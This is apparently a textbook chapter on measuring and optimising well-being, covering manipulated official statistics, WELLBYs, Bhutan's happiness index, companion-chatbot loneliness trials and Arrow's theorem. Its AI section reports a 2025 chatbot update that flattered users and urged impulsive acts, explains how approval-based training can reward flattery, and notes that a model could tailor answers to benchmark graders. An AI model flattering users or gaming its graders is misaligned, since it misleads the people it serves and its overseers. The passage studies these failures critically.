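Governments have manipulated even statistics that don't depend on anyone's feelings. Frey and Gallus quote a 2010 European Commission report that found "deliberate misreporting of figures" on Greece's deficit and debt. Other governments have changed definitions instead, for example by leaving the long-term unemployed out of the unemployment rate. Frey and Gallus expect governments to use the same methods on happiness figures.

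English hospitals show how staff can game an objective target without orders from above. The government set maximum waiting times, and from about the year 2000, managers who missed them risked losing their jobs. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reported that nine hospital trusts had wrongly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. Some staff had followed incorrect procedures, while others had changed the lists deliberately. Emergency departments later had to deal with patients within four hours of arrival, and Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described hospitals that left people waiting in ambulances outside so that the four-hour limit would not start running.

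Yet the English target also reduced waits for planned treatment, according to a 2010 study by Carol Propper and colleagues that compared England with Scotland, where managers did not face the same pressure. They found no sign that hospitals had neglected work that inspectors watched less closely, or had sent patients home in worse health. Evidence that some people gamed a target therefore doesn't prove that it did more harm than good.

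Objective figures can be manipulated, but outsiders can check them more easily. Cavallo could look up the price of milk, and auditors could read the hospitals' records. As the table shows, Frey and Gallus are only partly right when they say that nobody can check happiness data this way because the answers are subjective.

| Figure | How someone could distort it | How an outsider could find out |
|---|---|---|
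| Inflation | The government publishes false prices | Collect prices from shops |
| Waiting times | Hospital staff alter the lists | Inspect the records or ask patients |
| Life satisfaction | The government selects or invents answers | Run a separate survey |
| Life satisfaction | People answer strategically | Compare surveys that give people different reasons to lie |

If a government claimed that average life satisfaction had risen from 7.0 to 7.8 and an independent survey using the same question found no change, journalists would have good reason to suspect the official figure. Strategic answers from respondents are much harder to detect, because people who want to punish the government might give both surveys the same false answer.

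### What Bhutan and the UK Treasury do

Bhutan is the usual example of a state that maximises happiness, but its Gross National Happiness index is quite unlike the single survey question that Frey and Gallus have in mind. It combines 33 indicators in nine equally weighted areas of life, including health, schooling, use of time, culture and the environment. Life satisfaction has less than 4% of the total weight, so a person who lied about it alone would barely affect the index. However, most of the other indicators also rely on people's own answers to interviewers.

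For each indicator, the designers set a level that counts as sufficient. They call people "happy" if they reach it on at least 66% of the weighted indicators. The index is then:

GNH = 1 − (share of people not yet happy × the average share of indicators on which those people fall short)

In the 2022 survey, 51.9% of people were not yet happy, and they fell short on about 42.2% of the indicators. That gives 1 − (0.519 × 0.422), or about 0.78, up from 0.756 in 2015.

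An official who cared only about the index would concentrate on people just below the cutoff, as residence staff would with students who score 12 on the Lubben scale. Someone who is sufficient on 65% of the indicators adds 35 percentage points to the total shortfall, and if she reaches 66%, all 35 drop out of the calculation. Someone who moves from 30% to 31% reduces the total by only one point.

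The UK Treasury uses well-being data to assess proposals before ministers decide on them. Its unit is the WELLBY, which *A Handbook for Wellbeing Policy-Making* (Frijters and Krekel, 2021) defines as a one-point gain in one person's life satisfaction, on the usual 0-to-10 scale, lasting one year. The Treasury's 2021 supplementary guidance values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a ministry expects a programme to raise the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.2 points for two years, the expected gain is 400 WELLBYs. That gain is worth £5.2 million at the standard value, so the programme would pass if it cost £4 million.

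Survey respondents have little reason to lie in this system, because nobody judges the government by its average score. The danger is that ministries will forecast too large a gain. If the ministry predicts 0.3 points instead of 0.2, the same programme's estimated value rises to £7.8 million. Frijters and Krekel say the Treasury already marks down the benefits that ministries claim, because people who propose a project tend to be too optimistic about it.

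A ministry can also choose the research that suits it. Stutzer gives the example of a 1972 reform that made British children stay at school for an extra year. One study found that the extra year raised their life satisfaction as adults, and a later study found that it lowered their satisfaction. A ministry that wanted to lengthen schooling could cite the first study without lying. The Treasury at least sets a single value for a WELLBY, so ministries can't choose that number too.

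The UK system has so far had less influence than it would if every policy were ranked by its WELLBYs. *Wellbeing in policy*, a working paper that draws on the handbook, described the use of well-being evidence in British policy appraisal as "still experimental and immature". How ministries behave now may be a poor guide to how they would behave if most of their budgets depended on WELLBYs.

### The case for making well-being the goal

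In *A Happy Choice*, Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2019) want governments to go much further. They argue that governments already have to choose between clinics, roads and schools, and that without a common unit they fall back on gut feeling or on proxies such as economic growth. Life satisfaction, they argue, provides that unit and lets people judge their own lives.

Their rule is to rank policies by how much well-being each produces per pound, then fund them from the top until the budget runs out. Imagine a budget of £10 million and three proposals:

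| Proposal | Cost | WELLBYs | WELLBYs per £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | £4 million | 2,000 | 500 |
| Job training | £6 million | 1,800 | 300 |
| Park | £5 million | 1,000 | 200 |

After the government funds therapy and job training, a new proposal has to produce more than 300 WELLBYs per £1 million to displace the weakest existing policy. Officials can test each proposal against that threshold without comparing it with every other option.

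Frijters and colleagues expect this rule to change priorities. On their figures, recovering from depression adds about 0.71 points to a British person's life satisfaction, while doubling a household's income adds 0.14. They therefore favour more spending on mental health and relationships. (The comparison is a little unfair to income, because low mood is a symptom of depression and would probably lower someone's rating of her life by itself. They also cite a study of Swedish lottery winners that suggests a larger effect of income.)

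Frijters and colleagues acknowledge that people can lie about their life satisfaction and that the design of a survey can easily change the results. As their main safeguard, they want the government to publish estimates of how much each circumstance or policy affects life satisfaction, naming the best study for each. Anyone who disliked an estimate would have to produce a better one. They would likewise treat life satisfaction as the best measure until someone finds a better one.

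They think well-being measures could develop as the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, has. Health services use the QALY to compare treatments by how much healthy life they add. The first QALY measures were crude, but researchers challenged and improved them over decades, and new treatments must now be shown to be worth their cost.

Openness is a good defence against a ministry that picks convenient studies, because its opponents can see which ones it used. It is much less effective against strategic survey answers, because knowing a survey's methods doesn't tell critics whether respondents told the truth. The QALY is only a partial precedent, because its weights come from people who judge imaginary states of health and have no obvious reason to flatter or punish a government.

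Frijters and Krekel offer another answer in their handbook. They describe how departments hide spare money from central offices, for example by repainting walls every year to protect their budgets. They argue that such tactics would do less harm and need less policing if officials throughout the civil service sincerely shared the aim of improving well-being. This seems right about officials who already share the aim, but a government that needs figures to judge its officials usually can't be sure which of them do.

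The handbook's preface also says that fifty years of research has found patterns robust to the criticism that people can easily manipulate well-being data. Most of that research used answers people gave when nobody's job or budget depended on them. It is good evidence that the answers are informative under those conditions, which Frey and Gallus accept, but little evidence of whether they would stay informative once governments were judged by them.

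### Improving the rules instead

Even an index that nobody could falsify would not satisfy Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*. They think the idea of maximising happiness assumes a kindly ruler who only needs to be told what works. In their model, politicians pursue a mixture of aims:

G = G(H, P, I), subject to V ≥ V′

Politicians who are sure of re-election can pursue their own mix of aims, which includes the population's happiness, personal gain from power and their party's ideology. Those who might lose go after votes. Happier people may be more likely to vote for the government, but votes also depend on other things, and voters don't always credit or blame the government for what affects their lives. Neither kind of politician will maximise happiness just because economists have learned to measure it.

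An index also leaves important questions unanswered. Frey and Stutzer ask whether a court should award less money to an accident victim who adapts quickly to her injury than to one who never does, and whether materialistic people should pay less tax because losing income hurts them more. A government that only maximised happiness would tend to say yes to both. Frey and Stutzer think citizens have to settle such questions through a fair procedure before anyone can decide what to maximise.

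They propose instead to improve the institutions through which people pursue their own aims, alone or together. Researchers would study whether people are more satisfied where they can vote directly on policies, or where local councils decide more for themselves. Citizens and politicians could then debate the findings like any other evidence. *Happiness economics as technocracy* (2020), a reply to Frijters and colleagues, similarly calls for pluralistic and participatory well-being policy.

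People may value taking part in decisions as well as getting good results. Stutzer describes an experiment in which Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects either through representatives or by direct vote. Both groups chose much the same projects, but people who had voted directly were much more satisfied with the choice and more likely to think it fair.

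This is strong evidence that procedures matter to people, but weaker evidence against using an index. If taking part makes people more satisfied with their lives, a government that maximised life satisfaction would have a reason to let them take part. It could still go wrong if it consulted people only while this raised their scores, because many people think they are entitled to a vote whether or not it makes them happier.

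The two camps disagree more about who decides than about statistics. Frey and Stutzer want governments to publish happiness figures, preferably of several kinds and for each region, so that voters can compare regional governments. Stutzer even considers WELLBY-style comparisons of projects useful, but rejects a rule that turns them directly into decisions. People will have less reason to lie in a survey if it is only one of several sources of evidence.

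That compromise is sensible, but it does not remove the problem. If voters compare regions by their happiness figures, regional politicians will have the same temptations that Frey and Gallus describe. The advice to improve the constitution is also of little use to a health minister who has to divide a budget.

To protect the official figures, Frey's report suggests having an independent office produce them, as independent central banks set interest rates, and having trade unions, charities and universities publish rival indices. Frey does not expect too much from any of these bodies, because central banks often give in to governments and academics may keep quiet if they depend on public money. Rival surveys seem more promising, because a government that controls its own statistics office would still have to explain why Gallup's figures were different. The UN experts who want governments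 to run their own loneliness and life-satisfaction surveys would do well to keep Gallup's going too.

A government that followed Frijters and colleagues might ask how many WELLBYs a grant for Ines's animal hospital would produce, and would probably count both her satisfaction and the islanders' relief at having a vet nearby. A government that followed Frey and Stutzer would look at whether she can get a licence without knowing somebody on the council, and whether the islanders have a say in where the hospital goes.

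## What happened when companies and AI developers optimised for user satisfaction?

Companies can pursue a measure of people's feelings much faster than governments can, because they can change what millions of users see and count the responses within a day. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced a change to how the site chose posts for people's news feeds, citing research suggesting that connecting with friends online was good for well-being, while passively reading and watching might not be. Facebook began to favour posts that its software expected to produce "meaningful social interactions". In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported from internal documents that a like had earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30.

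A furious argument in the comments could therefore earn as many points as a friendly conversation. Publishers and political parties quickly learned this, and Facebook's own researchers warned that they were making their posts angrier because anger drew responses. The documents don't show whether users would have been happier without the change.

### The update that flattered people

Facebook inferred what was good for people from what they did. Developers of AI chatbots can also ask users whether they liked an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged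 them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and adjusting the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

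For example, suppose Ines asks a chatbot whether she should leave her course now and open the animal hospital without qualifying. The chatbot could advise her against it or tell her that she is brave and should trust her instincts. The first answer might score 8 out of 10 on the other signals and 5 on user approval, while the second might score 5 and 9.

| Answer | Other signals | Users' approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
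|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

Training would favour the flattering answer once approval counted for more than about 43% of the total. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none specifically measured flattery. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the good results from users. Those results were weak reassurance, because users' approval had also helped to train the model, and a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably do well on a test of whether people approved.

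OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, not the result of an experiment. The update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed to the flattery. So the episode doesn't show how much of it came from the thumbs-up data alone.

### What flattery does over three weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested flattery directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They instructed an earlier version of GPT-4o than the one OpenAI withdrew either to support the user's views or to stay neutral and present several perspectives. Some participants got a version that challenged their views, and others had no chatbot.

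The longest of their five studies lasted three weeks and included 1,364 American adults. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose situations in which agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. At the end, people with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. People with the flattering version felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. This gap was narrower than in the neutral group, which statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

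The effect is small, and satisfaction with social interactions was an exploratory measure rather than one of the study's main outcomes. The flattering and neutral versions did not differ detectably in their effects on people's general mood or on two of the main outcomes: how well understood people felt by other humans and how humble they were about their own opinions. The study is good evidence that flattery can slightly lower people's satisfaction with human company, but it doesn't show that flattery makes their lives worse overall.

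In another of the studies, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without being told which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A developer who chose between the versions by user preference would have released the flattering one.

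### Would long-term satisfaction be a better target?

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". Some evidence suggests that this would help. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to vary its behaviour in small steps, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship with the user.

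The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions about 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to about 4 points. The first ratings therefore overstated how much people would keep liking the relationship-seeking versions, so developers would get a more accurate measure by asking users later.

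But people also became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions. They reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, though four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. A developer who judged long-term satisfaction by how often people came back could mistake attachment for benefit.

Asking people how satisfied they are with a chatbot, even after a month, doesn't measure how satisfied they are with their human contact. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly well understood by the flattering chatbot but were less satisfied with human contact than the neutral group. Long-term ratings of the chatbot might have reflected the first effect but not the second. This is the problem of wrong weights again, and collecting the same ratings for longer would not solve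 it.

### Short-term relief from loneliness

Companion chatbots, which companies design to act as friends or romantic partners, might improve well-being specifically by reducing loneliness, which many of their users report. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that a conversation can help straight away. In one experiment, 54 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, and their average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 on a 100-point scale. It fell by a similar amount among people who talked to another participant, did not change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and rose among those who did nothing. These results leave out about half of the people recruited, mostly because they failed a confusing comprehension question, but including them did not change the main results.

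They then had 314 people talk to a chatbot every day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. The average loneliness score was 36.6 before the daily conversation and 30.7 after it. Most of this relief had evidently worn off by the next day, because scores drifted down by only about a point a day over the week. Scores in the comparison group drifted down too.

Temporary relief still has value, especially on a hedonist view of well-being. But the comparison group had nothing to do for those 15 minutes, so the trial can't show whether another pleasant activity would have helped as much. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the comparison group (14%), though the results remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

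### Trials lasting several weeks

The longer trials give less reason to expect a lasting effect, and their results depend a good deal on what the chatbot was compared with. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, as UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports. Students were in a less negative mood after texting Sam than after writing in the journal, but two weeks of texting Sam reduced their loneliness no more than journaling did.

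Sam's messages contained more expressions of empathy than the students' messages to each other. But students were more likely to express empathy in return when they were talking to a person, and Li suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it. The results fit this explanation, though the trial did not test it separately. First-year students also have plenty of people around them, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks chatbots could be more valuable to isolated older people.

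Another three-week trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), compared a companion chatbot with word games and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. People who used the chatbot reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks, which is some evidence against the fear that chatbots make people stop wanting company.

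One trial found a small benefit. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave some of 486 American students an app called Flourish for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster among those with the app. Flourish's chatbot encourages people to do things such as compliment someone or have a meaningful conversation, so the benefit may have come from contact with other people. Students on a waiting list also know they are missing out, which can affect their answers. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it.

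The largest of these loneliness trials came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. By the end, participants were on average very slightly less lonely but socialised very slightly less with other people. Since the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, the time of year or the holidays could have caused both changes.

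People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for their scores at the start. This doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers did not assign anyone to use ChatGPT heavily, and people whose month was going badly may have talked to it more.

The effects of voice and topic have better support, because the researchers did assign those. Compared with people who typed, those who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot. However, these estimates adjust for time spent, which the voices increased. They therefore compare people who used different versions for equally long, and because people chose how long to use the chatbot, these groups may differ in other ways.

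None of these trials lasted long enough to show what happens to people who rely on a chatbot for years. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters, for about a year. It found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, and linked this to less interaction with humans. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and participants chose how much to use the service. The researchers corrected statistically for dropouts, but this can't rule out that growing unhappiness led some participants to turn to the chatbot. Several of the chatbots in the trials were also built on models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may affect people differently.

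### If the score falls but nobody visits

Even if a chatbot permanently reduced people's loneliness, a lower loneliness score would not show how the gap between the company they have and the company they want had narrowed.

Suppose the other student at Ines's university, who is desperate for friends, wants eight hours of good company a week and has two, a gap of six hours. If she makes a friend and gains three hours, the gap falls to three. If she instead spends her evenings with a chatbot and comes to want only five hours, the gap also falls to three. The chatbot might also change neither number and only distract her from the gap. Her score on a loneliness questionnaire could improve by the same amount in all three cases.

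A hedonist would accept any of these improvements if it lasted and caused no pain later. A desire theorist would ask whether the student wanted to feel understood or wanted somebody to understand her, since a chatbot may be able to give her only the first. If she stopped wanting friends because she couldn't get any, her desires have shrunk as those of Elster's fox did. An objective-list theorist who counts friendship as a good would say that she still lacks it, unless a chatbot can be a friend.

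The effect of a chatbot also depends on what it replaces. A housebound widower who talks to one instead of watching television may lose nothing, but a student who talks to one instead of going to dinner with her neighbours may miss out on a friendship. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, add that someone who does not feel lonely today could still become worse at getting on with people through lack of practice. They also describe users who grieved when a company changed their chatbot or the chatbot lost its memory of them.

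Researchers should therefore measure human contact as well as loneliness, as Fang and colleagues did. If loneliness fell while contact stayed the same or rose, there would be little to worry about. If both fell, as in their trial, researchers would need a group without chatbots to find out whether the chatbot caused the declines. They would still have to ask people whether this was the life they wanted.

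### Grading answers about flourishing

Some researchers want to judge AI by more than satisfaction or loneliness. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests a model with 1,229 questions across seven areas: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have correct answers, including ones from professional licensing exams. Others describe realistic situations and ask for a written response, which other language models grade in the role of experts. The graders also consider areas outside a question's main subject, so they may grade an answer about money on what it implies for someone's character.

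The final score is a geometric mean, as in the Human Development Index. Of the 28 models that Hilliard and colleagues first tested, the best scored 72 out of 100. Faith was among the weakest areas.

The choice of areas can greatly affect a model's overall score. Six of the seven come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele at Harvard, who considers religious community a route to flourishing but not a main component of it. The benchmark's designers, led by the company Gloo, added faith as the seventh. If a model scored 30 in faith and 85 in every other area, its overall score would be about 73, compared with 85 if faith were left out. Someone who doesn't consider faith part of well-being would have no reason to see the lower score as a fault in the model.

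The benchmark measures only a model's answers, so a chatbot could answer all 1,229 questions very well and still keep a lonely person talking late into the night. A developer could also game it fairly easily by training a model on similar questions or rewarding answers that the grading models score highly. The resulting model might tailor its answers to the graders instead of flattering users. The benchmark is more useful for finding bad advice than for showing that a model improves anyone's life.

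### Measuring the people who use AI

Ruan and colleagues propose measuring people's lives with Flourishing Metrics, which cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being and combine surveys with records and data on behaviour. A second measure, Return on Flourishing, compares how much an AI system or policy improves these kinds of well-being with its costs and risks. This requires estimating what would have happened without the system, which the MIT and OpenAI trial could not establish. Safeguards would prevent a gain in one area, such as income, from hiding serious damage in another, such as relationships.

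Nobody has tested the framework in a field trial, and its weights have no empirical basis yet. Ruan and colleagues say flourishing should become a "governing objective function" for AI systems, but also that their measure is not ready to serve as an AI's reward. The second statement is more sensible. They are aware of Goodhart's law and hope that using several kinds of data will make the measure harder to distort. This should help against exaggerated survey answers, but a company that calculated its own Return on Flourishing could still choose a favourable estimate of how people would have fared without its product, much as a ministry can choose a favourable forecast of WELLBYs.

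*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda rather than a finished measure. The group, which includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants developers to build AI that supports human flourishing as well as avoiding harm. Users and communities would decide what flourishing means, and could ask a chatbot to hold them to their long-term goals when tempted by something easier. The group criticises existing tests, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark, for mostly grading single answers, and calls for studies that track changes in users' mood, loneliness, independence, skills and resilience over time.

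Such studies would measure people's lives, but they are slow, and developers update their models every few months. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore also want short-term measures that predict long-term flourishing, such as whether a conversation leaves people feeling more independent, competent and connected to others. These measures could fail in the same way as the thumbs-up button. A chatbot can make someone feel competent by praising poor work, and training it to produce that feeling would encourage such praise.

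Another of their suggestions, which is harder to fake, is to count a chatbot as successful if it helps someone complete a task and also teaches her to do it alone. If a chatbot helped Ines to diagnose sick animals, her tutors could check a month later whether she could do so without it. Telling her that she was brilliant would not raise the score, though a developer could still choose easy test cases or neglect her other needs.

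## Can many people's judgements of what is good be combined?

Even with a measure that suited Ines perfectly, her university would not know what to do, because it has thousands of students who want different things. It could combine their well-being scores, such as their life-satisfaction answers, but the same score may not mean the same thing for everyone. It could combine their preferences by having each student rank the things it might improve, but majority votes on those rankings may not produce an overall ranking. Or it could combine their judgements about whether particular lives are good and why, but majority votes on them may contradict one another even when each student's judgements are consistent.

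### Adding up scores

Suppose the university can afford either a careers adviser or an evening club. Only two students would benefit. The adviser would help Ines, and the club would help Marta, the student who is desperate for friends. The table shows how each option would change their life-satisfaction answers.

| | Ines | Marta | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careers adviser | 5 to 7 | stays at 5 | 1.0 |
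| Evening club | stays at 5 | 5 to 6 | 0.5 |

The adviser looks twice as good until the university learns that Marta avoids both ends of the scale. She gives a 4 to a life that most people would call a 2, and a 6 to one they would call an 8. Each of her points is therefore worth three of theirs, so the club would take her from 5 to 8 on their scale. The club's average gain is then 1.5, which makes it better than the adviser.

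If Marta had instead marked everything two points too low, she would have done less damage. Her gain from the club would still be one point, so the adviser would still win. But her marks could mislead a university that wanted to help whoever was worst off, because she would seem worse off than she is.

Researchers can look for differences in how people use a rating scale by asking them to rate vignettes or circles. Many of these differences cancel out over thousands of people, but not if the people who gain from one policy use the scale differently from those who gain from another. A WELLBY calculation, which adds up points of life satisfaction, has the same weakness.

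Benjamin and colleagues point out that economists who use happiness data also have to assume that well-being itself is comparable between people. Correcting Marta's answers shows what she would say if she used numbers as others do, but not whether her 8 feels as good as Ines's 8.

### Can anyone compare two minds?

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that nobody can scientifically compare different people's happiness. He recalled a story in which an official in India explained Bentham's principle of counting everyone's happiness equally to a Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this claim, but could think of no observation that would disprove it. He thought that treating people as equally capable of happiness was an ethical assumption, and a reasonable one. In *Interpersonal Comparisons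 of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, Robbins (1997) called the practical implications of his disagreement with another economist "very slender".

Sen (1999) recounts in *The Possibility of Social Choice* how this led economists from the 1940s onwards to stop weighing one person's gains against another's. They relied instead on a single test, which counts a change as an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Few real policies pass this test. A small tax on a billionaire that paid for thousands of children's vaccinations would fail, because the billionaire loses.

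One reply to Robbins comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who found it hard to see how people could understand anyone else's feelings without comparing them with their own. To recognise that Marta is lonely, Ines has to connect what Marta says and does with what loneliness would be like for herself. This shows that people cannot avoid comparing, but not that the comparisons are accurate.

Sen argues that comparing one person's gains with another's losses often doesn't require an exact scale. Nobody needs one to conclude that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. In the university's case, the adviser adds two of Ines's points and the club adds one of Marta's. If the university knows only that one of Marta's points is worth between 2.5 and 4 of Ines's, it can still conclude that the club is better. If the range is 1.5 to 4, it cannot tell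 which option is better.

Sen also suggests comparing something other than feelings, such as people's resources or what they are able to do. That makes comparison much easier, but a hedonist would say it compares the wrong thing.

Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, start from the claim that two people must be equally well off if they have the same preferences and the same health, income and everything else that matters to well-being. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't fully answer Robbins, because if feelings are among the things that matter, a researcher still has to find out whether the two people feel the same.

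Robbins was right that no observation can establish exactly how one person's happiness compares with another's. But economists don't have to reject every comparison, since rough ones are often enough to choose a policy.

### Three rankings that go in a circle

The university might avoid comparing feelings by asking students to vote. Suppose it asks Ines, Marta and a third student, Jonas, whether to spend its money on students' health, companionship or achievement.

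| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | Health | Companionship | Achievement |
| Marta | Companionship | Achievement | Health |
| Ines | Achievement | Health | Companionship |

Jonas and Ines prefer health to companionship, so health beats companionship by two votes to one. Jonas and Marta prefer companionship to achievement, so companionship beats achievement by the same margin. A sensible person with these two preferences would also prefer health to achievement. But Marta and Ines prefer achievement to health, so the majority preferences go in a circle.

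Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If the students first vote between health and companionship, health wins that vote but then loses to achievement. If they start with companionship and achievement, health is the final winner. If they start with achievement and health, companionship is the final winner.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Each of the three students has a consistent ranking, so better information about what they want would not remove the problem.

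### What Arrow proved

Majority voting might simply be a bad method. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which properties a good method should have, and whether any method could have them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five such conditions. For each one, the last column of the table gives a method that meets the other four.

| Condition | What it requires | A method that breaks it |
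|---|---|---|
| Any preferences | The method works whatever rankings people have | Majority voting, restricted to cases without circles |
| A proper ranking | The result orders the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties | Majority voting in every case |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group | A ranking that tradition has fixed in advance |
| No dictator | There is nobody whose preferences always prevail | Copying one person's ranking |
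| Independence | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | Giving points for first place, second place and so on |

Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings can meet all five conditions when there are at least three options and more than one person. The result applies to any index built only from people's rankings. Voting procedures also combine rankings, so the result still applies if a government would rather improve those procedures than maximise an index.

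Independence is the least obvious condition. Suppose three people rank four options, with four points for first place, three for second, and so on. Jonas puts health first and companionship second, while the other two put companionship first and health second. Companionship gets 11 points and health gets 10. If Jonas now moves companionship to the bottom of his list, it drops to 9 and health wins, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. Jonas may have moved it just to make health win. Jean-Charles de Borda, the method's best-known advocate, reportedly replied to this objection that his scheme was meant for honest people.

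But independence also excludes useful information. Someone who puts companionship last of four options may care about it less than someone who puts it second, but a method that meets the condition has to ignore these positions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, economists have said surprisingly little to justify the condition.

People can also give each option a grade, such as "excellent", "good" or "poor". If three people give companionship these three grades, its median grade is "good". Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed that ranking options by median grade, or by a refinement of it, satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem did not cover this way of voting. But people need to mean roughly the same thing by "good". Michael Morreau proved that a result closely related to Arrow's applies if their standards might be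 very different, so the scale-use problem affects grades as well as scores.

### Why strength of feeling is not enough

Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another, but adding that information need not remove the circle. Sen proved in 1970 that even if researchers could measure the strength of each person's preferences exactly, Arrow's result would still hold unless they could also compare that strength between people.

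To see why, suppose Ines gives achievement 9 and companionship 7, while Marta gives achievement 5 and companionship 8. Companionship has the higher total, 15 to 14. If a researcher records Ines's answers out of 100, as 90 and 70, but leaves Marta's unchanged, achievement wins by 95 to 78, even though Ines's preferences are no stronger than before. If nobody can compare the strength of her preferences with Marta's, neither scale is more correct, so the group's choice can't depend on which one the researcher uses. The independence condition also limits the method to two options at a time, and the only fact about them that stays the same under every change of units is which one each person prefers. That leaves only rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies.

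Comparisons help even without any measure of strength. Suppose we can rank all nine combinations of student and policy from the worst situation for anyone (1) to the best (9).

| Money goes to | Jonas | Marta | Ines | Worst-off student's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 9 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Companionship | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Achievement | 5 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

The students have the same preferences as before. A rule that favours the policy under which the worst-off student does best ranks companionship first, achievement second and health third. This ranking is not circular, and the rule meets Arrow's conditions once they allow for the additional information. But the rule would give up any gain to Jonas and Ines, however large, for the smallest gain to whoever is worst off.

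If researchers can also compare the size of people's gains, they can add them up, as utilitarians do. Suppose one policy would leave two people at 2 and 11 on a scale of well-being, and another would leave both at 6. The totals are 13 and 12, so a utilitarian chooses the first. Somebody who gives more weight to the worse off could add square roots instead, which gives about 4.73 for the first policy and 4.90 for the second. But this rule needs a meaningful zero. If the zero were moved down ten points, everyone's score would rise by 10, and the first policy would have the higher sum, at about 8.05 to 8.00.

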